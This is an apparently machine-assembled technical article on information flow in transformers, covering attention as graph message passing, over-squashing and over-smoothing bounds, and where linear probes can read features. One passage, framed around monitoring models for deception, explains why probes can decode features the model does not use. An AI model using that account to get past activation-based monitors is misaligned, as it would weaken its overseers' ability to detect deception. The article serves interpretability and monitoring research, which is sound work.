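# Information Bottlenecks in Attention and Where Features Can Be Read in a Transformer

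## Attention as message passing between tokens

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token at every layer, and uses the final vectors to predict the next token. Only attention carries information from one token to another; the rest of the network processes each token separately. A fact about a whole passage, such as whether a reviewer liked a film, therefore has to pass through attention to reach a later token. The available paths through attention, and how much information they can carry, limit the tokens at which that fact can be read.

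Researchers in graph learning have studied a similar problem for years. A graph neural network takes data made of nodes and links, such as molecules, and updates each node's vector using messages from its neighbours. These networks fail in known ways when messages have to travel far or are mixed too many times, and theorems explain why. Some of those theorems now have versions for language models. These versions matter in practice to people who read a model's internal activations, for instance to monitor it for deception, because those readers must choose which tokens to look at.

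### Inside a transformer

The sentence "The film was long but I loved it." has nine positions if each word and the full stop make one token, though real tokenizers often split words differently. Here and below, a position means a place in the sequence together with the column of activations that the model computes there.

The model starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. Each position then has a residual stream, a vector that is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

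Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. At every position i, a head multiplies the residual stream hᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ = Qhᵢ, a key kᵢ = Khᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vhᵢ. The attention weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d), with t running over all positions up to and including i

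Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax makes the weights positive and normalises them to sum to one. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a fourth matrix O maps the sum back into the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine which positions a head moves information from, while V and O separately determine what information it moves. For example, a head could put nearly all its weight on "loved" but copy only the tense.

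The limit on t comes from the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. These models are trained to predict the next token, and a position that could attend to that token would already have access to the answer. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero et al., 2026) writes the mask as adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero.

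The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that takes the stream at one position, transforms it nonlinearly and adds the result back at the same position. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position alone.

### The two updates side by side

The general form of message passing comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*. They wanted to predict quantum properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and they noticed that at least eight existing models fitted one scheme. In each round, every node collects messages from its neighbours, sums them, and combines the sum with its own previous state. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, put attention into that scheme and arrived at the transformer's own equations. Joshi's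 version lets every token attend to every other; Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, wrote out the causal one, where the sum stops at position i. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the terms match like this:

| | Message passing | Causal attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Node and its state | node i with vector hᵢ | position i with residual stream hᵢ |
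| Neighbours of i | N(i), which comes with the data | every j ≤ i |
| Message from j to i | M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ), where eᵢⱼ describes the edge | αᵢⱼ O V hⱼ, for each head |
| Aggregation | mᵢ = sum of messages over N(i) | mᵢ = sum of messages over all heads and all j ≤ i |
| Update | hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ) | zᵢ = hᵢ + mᵢ, then hᵢ′ = zᵢ + MLP(zᵢ) |
| Readout | a function of all final node vectors | the final position's vector |

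So the attention weights are the edge weights, and the update function U is the residual addition followed by the MLP. This is an identity between formulas, so it implies nothing about how any trained model behaves, and a theorem about graphs carries over only if its assumptions also hold for transformers. The last row shows an important difference. Gilmer and colleagues' readout takes in every atom, whereas a language model must fit everything it needs to predict the next token into one vector.

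In the resulting attention graph for the first five tokens of the example, "The film was long but", each token sends to itself and to every later token. "The" therefore receives only from itself, "film" from two positions, "was" from three, "long" from four and "but" from all five. This makes fifteen arrows for each head in each layer, ten of them between different positions, and none runs from a later token to an earlier one.

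With a second layer, information can also travel indirectly. Information from "film" can reach "but" directly, or through "was" and "long", which already carry some of it. Lee and Clark call the set of indirect paths between two tokens their runway. They point out that the later token has limited control over it. Attention at "but" can give "long" more or less weight, though it cannot select only the part of "long" that came from "film".

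The graph becomes very large for realistic models and prompts. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) treats each intermediate vector as a node and each head's contribution from one position to another as a separate edge. A 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer then gives 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges, and all but 9,303 of those edges belong to attention. Counting only the final position in the last layer reproduces these totals exactly. The other positions can be left out because nothing the last layer computes there can reach the prediction.

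### Where the likeness fails

A transformer computes new edge weights for every prompt, in every layer and head, whereas the bonds in a molecule are fixed. Graph attention networks are closer to transformers because they weight neighbours by a similar formula, but the data still determine which nodes are neighbours.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) treated attention weights as independent of the input when they bounded the influence of one token on another in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) notes that this leaves the queries and keys out of the calculation. Changing "loved" to "hated" changes the value that a head moves, which the bound covers. It may also change where later heads attend, which the bound doesn't cover. Barbero and colleagues regard the assumption as a way to keep the bound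 simple. Lee and Clark make the same assumption and argue that the pattern of propagation would be the same without it. Their argument seems right about which routes exist, but less reliable about how strong those routes are on a given prompt.

Transformers also differ from graph networks in how they treat order. A graph network gives the same answer however a molecule's atoms are labelled, as it should. Reordering the words of a sentence changes its meaning, so transformers add position encodings, which carry information about where each token is. Joshi describes these as hints because they suggest an order without enforcing one. The causal mask makes position matter more directly, because it gives the first and last positions quite different neighbourhoods, whatever tokens are there.

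In a dense causal graph, each token is one hop from every earlier token, whereas atoms at opposite ends of a molecule may be many bonds apart.

### Features, probes and four separate claims

A feature is a property of the text or of the computation that the activations represent, usually as a direction in the residual stream. The standard tool for finding one is a linear probe, a small classifier with the formula

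score = w·x + b

where x is the activation vector at some layer and position, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. The score measures how far x points along the direction w. Above zero, the probe answers "the reviewer liked it"; below, "the reviewer didn't". Some authors give x only a layer index. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) writes the token position into the formula too, which is the better habit, since success at the full stop is no evidence about "film". There is also some reason to expect so simple a tool to work: each layer takes its own input from the stream by a linear projection, so a property stored along a direction is in a form that later layers can pick up.

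"The model knows the verdict at this position" can mean four things. In the example, the verdict is that the reviewer loved the film. Changing "loved" to "hated" gives a second sentence that helps distinguish the four meanings.

The verdict is *reachable* at a position if the mask lets it get there. At "film" it does not. The activations there depend on "The" and "film" and nothing else, so the two versions of the sentence produce identical vectors at that position in every layer, and no probe can separate them. (A probe at "film" might still beat chance on a collection of real reviews, if people who write "film" are kinder than people who write "movie". It would have found a correlation in the data, which is a different thing from the verdict of this sentence.)

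A position is *sensitive* to "loved" if its activation changes when that token changes. The usual measure is the size of the derivative of the position's activation with respect to the input at "loved". Every position from "loved" onwards is sensitive to some degree, though it may be tiny, because a softmax never gives a permitted position a weight of exactly zero. Gladia Research Group's *Attention sinks from the graph perspective* observes that most attention weights are very close to zero and a few links carry nearly all the weight.

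The sentiment is *readable* at a token if a probe can decode it there. A probe is likely to succeed at "loved", but that result is not very informative because the word itself reveals the sentiment. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a probe can score well by memorising word identities, and describes control tasks, which assign random labels to words, as a check for this. Success at the full stop is more informative because that token carries no sentiment of its own, so a probe that tells "loved" from "hated" there has decoded information that attention moved from earlier tokens.

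Finally, the verdict is *used* at a position if the model's output depends on it there. If the prompt goes on to ask whether the reviewer liked the film, we can test this by replacing the verdict at the full stop with the one from the "hated" version and checking whether the answer flips. If it does, the model was using that copy. Otherwise, later positions may have got the verdict directly from "loved", which is one hop away, leaving the copy at the full stop unused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions such leftover information as a reason a good probe score does not establish dependence. The last layer is an extreme case, since a probe may well succeed at an early position there even though the next-token prediction cannot depend on what the probe reads.

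A model can use a feature at a position only if the feature has reached that position, so use requires sensitivity, and sensitivity requires reachability. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* calls readability necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. Readability by a linear probe is not strictly necessary, however, because a probe may score low when the model stores the feature in a form the probe is too simple to decode.

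*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures, in one case, how much the features a probe reads differ from those the model uses. It took a probe for true and false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the probe's direction into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many parts, few of which are active at once. It then ranked those features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. These percentages come from one probe on one model and could differ elsewhere. Still, a monitoring team that relied only on this probe's weights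 would have put much of its trust in features that hardly affect the answer.

### Three failures from graph learning

Under-reaching occurs when two nodes are more hops apart than the network has layers, so a signal from one never reaches the other. Over-squashing is the loss of sensitivity that occurs when information from many sources must pass through few routes or one fixed-size vector. Over-smoothing occurs when repeated averaging makes the vectors at different nodes similar.

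Under-reaching leaves nothing for a probe to find. Over-squashing may leave a trace of an early token that is too faint to decode, and over-smoothing may make the vectors at neighbouring positions so similar that a probe cannot tell which token a feature belongs to. Arroyo and colleagues match over-smoothing with what transformer researchers call rank collapse, and over-squashing with representational collapse, in which the final vectors of two different prompts become nearly equal as the prompts get longer.

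Under-reaching occurs when a network has too few layers to carry information between distant nodes. Alon and Yahav (2020) state in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* that a graph network needs at least K layers for a node to receive information from K hops away. Lee (2025) observes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* that a transformer with all-to-all attention meets this requirement with a single layer. The causal mask creates one large exception, because it prevents tokens from receiving information from later tokens, so no number of layers will carry information from "loved" back to "film".

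Over-squashing is harder to judge because the original argument for it does not apply directly to transformers. Alon and Yahav reasoned that as layers are added to a graph network, each node receives information from exponentially more nodes but must store it in a vector of fixed size. In a transformer, each position can already attend to all earlier tokens in the first layer, so adding layers does not extend its reach. As a remedy, Alon and Yahav connected every node to every other in only the last layer of existing graph networks and retrained them, which reduced the error by 42% on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. A transformer has something close to this connectivity in every layer. Even graph researchers dispute how important the problem is, and *Position* (2026) questions whether over-squashing matters much in practical applications.

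Because the softmax weights sum to one, more attention to one token means less to others. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) contrasts this zero-sum competition with graph attention, where only local neighbours compete. A trained model can also develop a bottleneck that the causal mask doesn't require. In a five-token example from *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), all information from the first three tokens passes through the fourth, but the fifth attends mostly to itself, so much of that information is lost. Barbero and colleagues base their argument on the mask, which makes all routes run forward and end in a single vector at the last position. A token near the start has far more routes to that vector than a token near the end.

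## How many routes lead from each token to the last one

Counting the routes between two tokens takes only arithmetic, but a route may carry a lot of influence or almost none. Researchers studying why graph neural networks lose distant information developed a way to weight the routes. Their method also applies to causal attention under a few assumptions, which matter a good deal when deciding where to read a feature.

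### From crowded trees to a formula

Alon and Yahav demonstrated over-squashing with a puzzle on binary trees. Every leaf has a letter and a number, the root has only a number, and the network must output the letter of the leaf whose number matches the root's. The pairing changes with every example, so the root needs information from all the leaves. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and everything the root receives about them comes through the two nodes just below it. At depth 4, a graph convolutional network, which mixes neighbours in fixed proportions, reached only 70% accuracy on its training examples. At depth 5, none of the four kinds of network they tried could fit the training data perfectly.

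Graph attention networks still solved the task at depth 4. In Alon and Yahav's explanation, attention at the root can ignore the branch without the answer, so one vector has to hold only half of the leaves, and the network can handle one more level of the tree.

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, turned this intuition into a formula. They measured how much the vector at node i changes when the input at node s changes. If the two nodes are r + 1 hops apart and the network has r + 1 layers, then

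|∂hᵢ⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ / ∂xₛ| ≤ (ab)ʳ⁺¹ · [Âʳ⁺¹]ᵢₛ

The constants a and b cap how steeply the update and message functions can respond to their inputs. The matrix Â records which nodes are neighbours, counting each node as its own neighbour, and its entries are smaller when the two nodes have many neighbours. Powers of Â sum over walks. For example, [Â²]ᵢₛ is the sum of Âᵢₖ times Âₖₛ over every middle node k, which covers all the two-step walks from s to i. The right-hand side is therefore a weighted count of routes, multiplied by a constant. On a binary tree, the matrix entry for a node r + 1 hops away is 1/(2·3ʳ), which is 1/486 at six hops.

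Derivatives take a lot of computation on large graphs, so graph researchers mostly use substitutes that take less. Topping and colleagues proposed a curvature for each edge, which is always above −2 and comes close to −2 when the edge connects two neighbourhoods that have few other connections. They proved that near such an edge, many nodes two hops apart respond only weakly to one another. Effective resistance, an idea from electrical circuits, depends on whole paths between two nodes. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (Attali, Pernelle and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for separate paths, which is 1 divided by the sum of the inverses of their lengths. One path of two edges has a resistance of 2, and two such paths side by side have a resistance of 1. Commute time is the average number of steps a random walk takes from one node to another and back.

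Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that commute time is undefined on a causal graph, the kind language models use. A walk that follows the arrows from "film" to "but" can never return, so the round trip has no finite average length. The standard formulation of effective resistance excludes causal graphs too. Lee suggests that early tokens have something like a low resistance to the end of the text, because so many paths lead there, but this remains an analogy. A result for transformers requires returning to the derivative.

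### The bound for causal attention

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, asked how much the final vector at the last position, yₙ, changes when the embedding of token i changes. To simplify the transformer, they assumed that each layer has one head, that the head copies vectors without transforming them, that each normalisation step divides by a constant β, and that the attention weights stay the same when the input changes. Their derivation has three steps.

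Take the attention part of one layer first. Position j receives its own stream plus a weighted sum of the streams at positions up to j. If the stream at position i moves a little, the result at j moves by αⱼᵢ/β₁ times as much. If i and j are the same position, the residual connection also passes on the whole change. Both effects fit into one edge weight:

eⱼᵢ = αⱼᵢ/β₁ + δⱼᵢ

where δⱼᵢ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. When i comes after j, the causal mask makes the edge weight zero.

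Next comes the MLP, which works at position j alone. If it can magnify a change by at most a factor σ, then with the residual connection the change grows by at most 1 + σ/β₂. One full layer therefore satisfies

‖∂hⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ / ∂hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ (1 + σ/β₂) · eⱼᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Finally, the chain rule joins the layers. It multiplies the derivatives along each route and adds up the routes, and the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. For three layers this gives

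‖∂yₙ / ∂hᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ C · Σ eₙₖ⁽²⁾ · eₖⱼ⁽¹⁾ · eⱼᵢ⁽⁰⁾

where the sum runs over all positions j and k with i ≤ j ≤ k ≤ n, and C collects the constants. A network with L layers has L factors in each product and L − 1 intermediate positions. This has the same form as the bound of Topping and colleagues, with attention weights in place of a fixed list of neighbours.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to several heads and restores the learned matrices. Each edge's weight becomes the sum of its attention weights across all H heads, plus the same residual term δⱼᵢ, and the constant now depends on the sizes of the matrices. The end point can be any position, which is useful because a probe may be placed anywhere.

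The bound is too large to be of much use as an absolute number. Each head's weights sum to one, so the edge weights into any position add up to H + 1. Over L layers, the bounds for all the input tokens together come to at least (H + 1)ᴸ, which is about 4 × 10⁴⁸ for a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Each token's share of the total is more informative.

### Five tokens and three layers

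In a model with three layers and one head per layer, the opening of the earlier example, "The film was long but", has three routes from "long" to the final vector at "but". Each route is defined by its positions after the first and second layers, and it can never move to the left. It can stay at "long" through both layers, stay for the first and move to "but" in the second, or move to "but" in the first layer. The token "but" has only one route, which stays in place, while "The" has fifteen.

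We need attention weights to turn routes into influence. The simplest choice is uniform attention, in which "but" gives one fifth of its attention to each of the five tokens, "long" gives a quarter to each of the first four, and so on. The table gives each token's share of the total influence for a model with no residual connections and for one in which each layer's output is half residual stream and half attention.

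| Token | Routes to the last vector | Share without residual connections | Share with half residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 15 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| film | 10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| was | 6 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| long | 3 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| but | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

These numbers can be explained by a random walk backwards through the layers. The walk starts at "but" after the last layer and, at each layer down, picks at random among the tokens that the current position attends to. A token's share is the chance that the walk ends there. Every step either stays put or goes left, and the walk cannot leave "The" once it gets there, so "The" gets two thirds of the influence in the third column with only 15 of the 35 routes. With residual connections, the walk has an even chance at each layer of staying where it is instead of picking among the attended tokens. The chance of never leaving "but" rises from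 0.2³ = 0.008 to 0.6³ = 0.216, and the shares now form a U.

I would be careful with this U, though, because it depends on the model being shallow.

With six layers instead of three, the shares fall steadily from the first token to the last: 0.62, 0.19, 0.09, 0.052 and 0.047. With ten layers, "The" has a share of 0.85. Barbero and colleagues proved that under the same half-and-half mixing, the final vector comes to depend on the first token alone as the number of layers grows without limit. They present this as a limiting case that many mechanisms in real models prevent. The right arm of the U is also only one token wide, since it consists of the last token's own residual stream, so it gives no reason to expect the tokens just before the last one to do well.

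In a realistic model with 32 layers and 1,000 tokens of input, the first token has about 2 × 10⁵⁹ routes to the last vector, the next-to-last token has 32, and the last token has one. The number of routes between two positions depends only on how far apart they are and how many layers lie between them. After a single layer, there is one route from each earlier token, so any feature a probe finds there came directly from its source. By the middle of the network, the same feature may have come through almost any combination of the tokens in between.

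### Copying and the U-shaped curve

Trained models do not attend uniformly, so experiments are needed to show whether the route count matters in practice. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, long strings of ones with a single zero at either the start or the end, and asked it to name the element in that position. Naming the first element was considerably easier. When the zero came last, the model started answering "one" once the string reached about 300 elements. It did better when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be a one, and when the string alternated between ones and zeros.

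The gap between the first and last element is what we would expect from the route count. The effect of the hint is weaker evidence. A hint presumably works by changing the attention weights, which the bound takes as given, so the bound would have been compatible with a hint that did nothing. Representational collapse could also explain the errors on long strings, and the copying test does not distinguish it from the route count explanation. Newer models have replaced Gemini 1.5, so the figure of 300 does not indicate the length at which a current model would fail.

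Models of that period also retrieved facts less reliably from the middle of a long prompt than from near the start or the end, a pattern that researchers call "lost in the middle". Barbero and colleagues attribute the better retrieval near the start to the extra routes, and near the end to a preference for recent tokens, which the model learns because recent tokens usually help most in predicting the next one. That seems plausible, but it means that the geometry of the mask explains only the better retrieval near the start.

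Lee and Clark have a different account of the middle. Tokens there lie on the indirect paths between a great many other pairs of tokens, and they may lose some of their own distinctness by carrying so much. Lee and Clark also identified a mechanism by which this could get worse from layer to layer. Suppose that earlier mixing has added the same vector c to every token. The score that position i gives to position j changes from qᵢ·Khⱼ to

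qᵢ·Khⱼ + qᵢ·Kc

The extra term is the same for every j, so the softmax cancels it and the attention weights don't change. The values do change, and because the weights sum to one, the head's output gains exactly Vc. The attention weights therefore don't depend on what all the tokens have in common, but the head still passes it on in full. Lee and Clark call the resulting build-up of redundant information a runway cascade.

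They address this by weakening attention to tokens whose information has probably already arrived. For each position, the modified model compares every earlier token with the token immediately before that position. If the two are similar, it reduces the attention weight on the earlier token, then rescales all the weights to sum to one again. This adds no parameters.

Lee and Clark trained standard and modified models from scratch, with 50 to 750 million parameters, on 20 billion tokens of web text. They hid a five-digit passkey in a longer text and asked the models to repeat it. The models in the main test had 450 million parameters and had trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. At 1,280 tokens, the standard model found the passkey less than 20% of the time and the modified one more than 60%. In a separate test at 1,216 tokens, the standard model was more accurate when the passkey was near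 the start or end of the text than when it was in the middle. The modified model did better at every depth and had no dip in the middle.

This is better evidence than the copying test because it changes the flow of information without changing the training data or model size. But both lengths are beyond what the models had trained on, so the U may partly reflect the unfamiliar lengths. The modification also changes attention everywhere, and it might help for reasons unrelated to indirect paths. Lee and Clark ruled out one simple alternative, since a model that just penalises distance did not match their results. But comparing each token with an average of all the preceding tokens worked about as well as comparing it with the last one, which suggests that the details of their account matter little. At the training length, the modification improved validation loss by only about 0.02 and made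 training 31% slower.

### Curvature and false answers

The curvature of Topping and colleagues describes edges in a fixed graph, but a related measure, Forman–Ricci curvature, also works with attention weights. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* applies it to hallucinations, answers that contain false or unsupported statements. The experiments tested four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B) on 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 3,610 from NQ-Open. GPT-4 judged which answers were hallucinations, and agreed with human checks on 87% to 92% of a sample. On NQ-Open, curvature in the last layer tended to be lower for hallucinated answers in all four models. The researchers interpret low curvature as a sign that information has few alternative routes.

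The detector is a linear probe on simple statistics, mainly how widely each head spreads its attention, because curvature would take too long to compute. Its AUC ranged from 73.5 to 85.3. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so 50 is guessing. The detector improved on two earlier methods by about 3.4 points on average, but with the basic set of statistics, at least one of those methods did better in three of the sixteen comparisons.

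The case for using spread as a substitute for curvature is that evenly spread attention minimises the penalty in the curvature formula. In Llama, however, hallucinated answers had both more diffuse attention and lower curvature, which is the opposite of what the substitution would suggest. In Phi-4 and Qwen, tokens in hallucinated answers instead attended more to themselves. Attention patterns clearly contain some information about whether an answer is false, but it is much less clear that they show a bottleneck. The paper acknowledges that its measures cannot distinguish impaired information flow from a model not knowing the answer.

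### What fixed attention leaves out

Both bounds treat attention weights as constants. Attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another on a single prompt, make the same simplification. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* derives the term that this leaves out. Write oᵢ for a head's output at position i before the matrix O. For an earlier position j, the full derivative is

∂oᵢ / ∂hⱼ = αᵢⱼ · [V + (vⱼ − oᵢ)(qᵢᵀK)/√d]

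The bounds keep only the V in the brackets. The other term comes from the change in the attention weight, and it is large when the query at i is strongly sensitive to the key at j and the value at j differs from what the head was already producing. This term can be larger than V.

Strictly speaking, then, Barbero and colleagues bounded the sensitivity of a transformer with frozen attention. But the missing term is also multiplied by αᵢⱼ, so a larger constant would cover it as long as the activations stay within some range. (A position's effect on its own query needs an extra term, but a larger constant covers this too, because the residual connection already gives that edge a weight of at least one.) Sensitivity can still be described in terms of weighted routes, but the relative strengths in the table could change a great deal.

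A derivative also describes only very small changes, and replacing a word is not a small change. Barbero and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe immediately before the current token, and otherwise attends to the start of the text. When the preceding token is an ordinary word, the head gives it little attention and the derivative is tiny, but replacing that word with an apostrophe changes the head's output completely.

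Running the whole model twice avoids both problems. Barbero and colleagues did this with Gemma 7B and a short biography of Shakespeare, changing "greatest" to "best" and comparing the vectors at every position and layer. Attention could change in response to the edit. The effect spread much further when they removed the special token at the start of the text. One word in one passage is not enough to establish a general pattern, but the method takes little compute and is more informative than the bound for choosing a probe position.

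### Low sensitivity and readable features

Even if we knew the true sensitivities, a low one would not show that a probe must fail. In the example without residual connections, "but" contributes only 0.008 of the final vector. Suppose the word could be either "but" or "and", and the choice puts +1 or −1 along a direction that no other token uses. The final vector then has +0.008 or −0.008 along that direction, so a probe can identify the word every time by checking the sign.

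Interference would make the probe fail. If "The" could also put +1 or −1 along the same direction, its contribution of 0.67 would hide the 0.008. Rounding can also make the probe fail when the numbers become small enough. So whether a feature is readable depends on the size of its trace relative to everything else along that direction, and the bounds give no information about everything else.

High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that information gets through either. In *Short-Range Oversquashing*, Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025) used two tasks to show that sensitivity and information don't always go together. In the first, taken from earlier work, a label has to travel around a ring to a node r hops away. They proved that a network can do this exactly with fixed-size vectors, however large r is, because each node only has to pass the label along. In practice, though, gradients shrink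 as the ring grows, and graph convolutional networks fail to learn the task.

In the second task, which they designed themselves, n source nodes and n target nodes all connect to one central node. Each target needs the label of one particular source, so the central node has to hold all n labels. Every message travels only two hops. As n grew, the accuracy of graph convolutional networks fell while their gradients shrank only slightly. The usual warning signs also don't reveal the problem, because the effective resistance between a source and a target is 2 for every n and the curvature theorem does not apply.

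Mishayev and colleagues conclude that "over-squashing" has been used for two separate effects, vanishing gradients over long distances and a shortage of room in a vector. They cite a position paper in which Adrian Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Federico Errica argue more broadly that graph researchers have conflated several of these notions. The distinction seems right, although the shortage of room is harder to specify than it sounds. The minimum vector size that Mishayev and colleagues proved is only about 21 numbers in total for 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, yet networks with 1,024 numbers per node still struggled. They suspect that the main difficulty is learning to pack a large set of items into one vector without distorting it.

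A transformer solved the same task perfectly at every size tested, because each target could attend directly to its source. Language models have this advantage whenever a later token can attend to the token it needs. They lose it when a probe or the next-token prediction depends on the vector at a single position. The bounds from Barbero and colleagues concern sensitivity, so they do not show how much of a long text such a vector holds.

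## How repeated mixing makes tokens alike, and what slows it

Over-smoothing can arise in a transformer because each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. If many layers in a row average the same tokens, the differences between them shrink, and in the extreme case every position ends up with the same vector.

Repeated averaging on its own makes tokens alike very quickly. Other parts of a real transformer counteract this, and researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how well.

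### Averaging two tokens

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, measured how alike the tokens are by their distance from the mean:

μ(X) = √( ‖x₁ − x̄‖² + … + ‖xₙ − x̄‖² )

Here xᵢ is the vector at position i and x̄ is the average of all n vectors. The distance is zero only if all the vectors are identical.

Their smallest example has two tokens and a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second splits its attention equally between both tokens, so the attention matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (½, ½). Suppose each token's vector is a single number, 1 for the first and 5 for the second, and a layer only averages these numbers with the attention weights.

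| Layers | First token | Second token | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

Each row of the matrix sums to one, so averaging preserves whatever the two tokens have in common. The second token starts 4 higher than the first, and each layer halves the difference. The first token never changes, so the second approaches its value.

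Much the same happens in longer texts. Under uniform attention over 1,000 tokens, the backward random walk from the previous section takes eight or nine layers on average to get from the last token to the first, so a 32-layer model that only averaged would end with almost the same vector at every position.

### The collapse theorems

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that pure attention collapses even faster than this example suggests. Their networks have learned queries, keys and values but no residual connections and no MLPs. If r is a measure of how far the tokens are from being identical, one single-head layer changes it to at most

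r′ ≤ (4β/√d) · r³

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and β caps the size of the weight matrices. If the constant is 1 and r starts at 0.5, three layers bring it down to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001.

The cube comes from the softmax. Anything all tokens share cancels out of the attention weights, as the previous section showed for Lee and Clark's runway cascade. Once the tokens are nearly alike, every position has nearly the same attention weights and takes nearly the same average, so each layer mixes more thoroughly than the one before. The bound guarantees collapse only when the weight matrices and the differences between tokens are small enough, but in Dong and colleagues' experiments, pure attention collapsed under much broader conditions.

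This proof doesn't cover language models, because it needs every token to attend to every other. In the two-token example, the first token can never attend to the second, so the two rows of weights never become the same and the difference only halves. Wu and colleagues proved a result that does include the causal mask. After t layers of pure attention,

μ ≤ C · (1 − εʳ)^(t/r)

where C is a constant and ε is the smallest weight that any token gives to a token it may attend to. The exponent r is now the radius of the attention graph, which is the number of hops that the first token's information needs to reach the token farthest from it. With a full causal mask the radius is 1. In the example ε is ½, so the formula gives exactly the halving in the table.

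The formula guarantees very little for long texts. Uniform attention over 1,000 tokens has ε = 0.001, so 32 layers reduce the bound by only about 3%, although the actual collapse is much faster. Trained heads give many tokens weights far below 0.001, which weakens the guarantee further.

A larger radius slows the collapse. If each token may attend only to itself and the token before it, the radius is one less than the number of tokens. Wu and colleagues tested several masks on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens, using the attention layers of BERT, an older model whose tokens normally attend in both directions. Pure attention collapsed under every mask, but more slowly under the local ones. Dussolle and Liò (2025) point out in *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* that a graph with a large radius tends to have bottlenecks, so a mask that reduces over-smoothing may increase over-squashing.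 Their derivation combines an inequality with a result about ordinary graphs, so it supports a tendency but not an exact relationship between the two effects.

### Residual connections, MLPs and normalisation

A residual connection gives every token a route that skips attention. Dong and colleagues observed that a token's original vector survives along this route, so with some choices of weights the tokens never collapse, however deep the network is. The simplest such choice sets all the value matrices to zero, which also stops all communication between tokens. Their observation shows that collapse can be avoided, but not that trained models avoid it.

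Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that whether repeated mixing makes tokens alike depends on the value and output weights. In the two-token example, suppose a single number h replaces those weights, so that each token becomes its old value plus h times its average. The first token is then multiplied by 1 + h, and the difference between the tokens by 1 + h/2. Normalisation later rescales the vectors, so the outcome depends on the ratio of these two factors.

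With h = 1, the first token doubles while the difference grows only by half, so the tokens become relatively more alike. With h = −0.5, the first token shrinks by half and the difference by only a quarter, so the tokens become relatively more distinct even though the layer averages them. The general theorem assumes that every layer has the same weights and attention, and that every attention weight is positive, but a causal mask sets some of those weights to zero. The theorem refutes the claim that transformers must over-smooth, but it can't predict what a particular language model does.

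In Dong and colleagues' bound, MLPs slow the collapse because they can magnify small differences between tokens. But Dong and colleagues note that MLPs that magnify differences more also make the model more sensitive to small changes in its input.

They also concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, because rescaling vectors can't raise the rank of the matrix they form. Wu and colleagues showed that this conclusion was too strong. They gave the two-token example vectors of length one in a plane and a value matrix that adds w times the first coordinate to the second. With w = 2, the first token settles at (0, 1), and for some starting points the second settles at (−0.5, −0.87), nearly the opposite direction. The value matrix cancels the pull of the first token, and the rescaling maintains that cancellation from layer to layer. But in their simulations, only a fairly small range of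 starting points led to this. They also proved that some other value matrices lead to full collapse despite normalisation.

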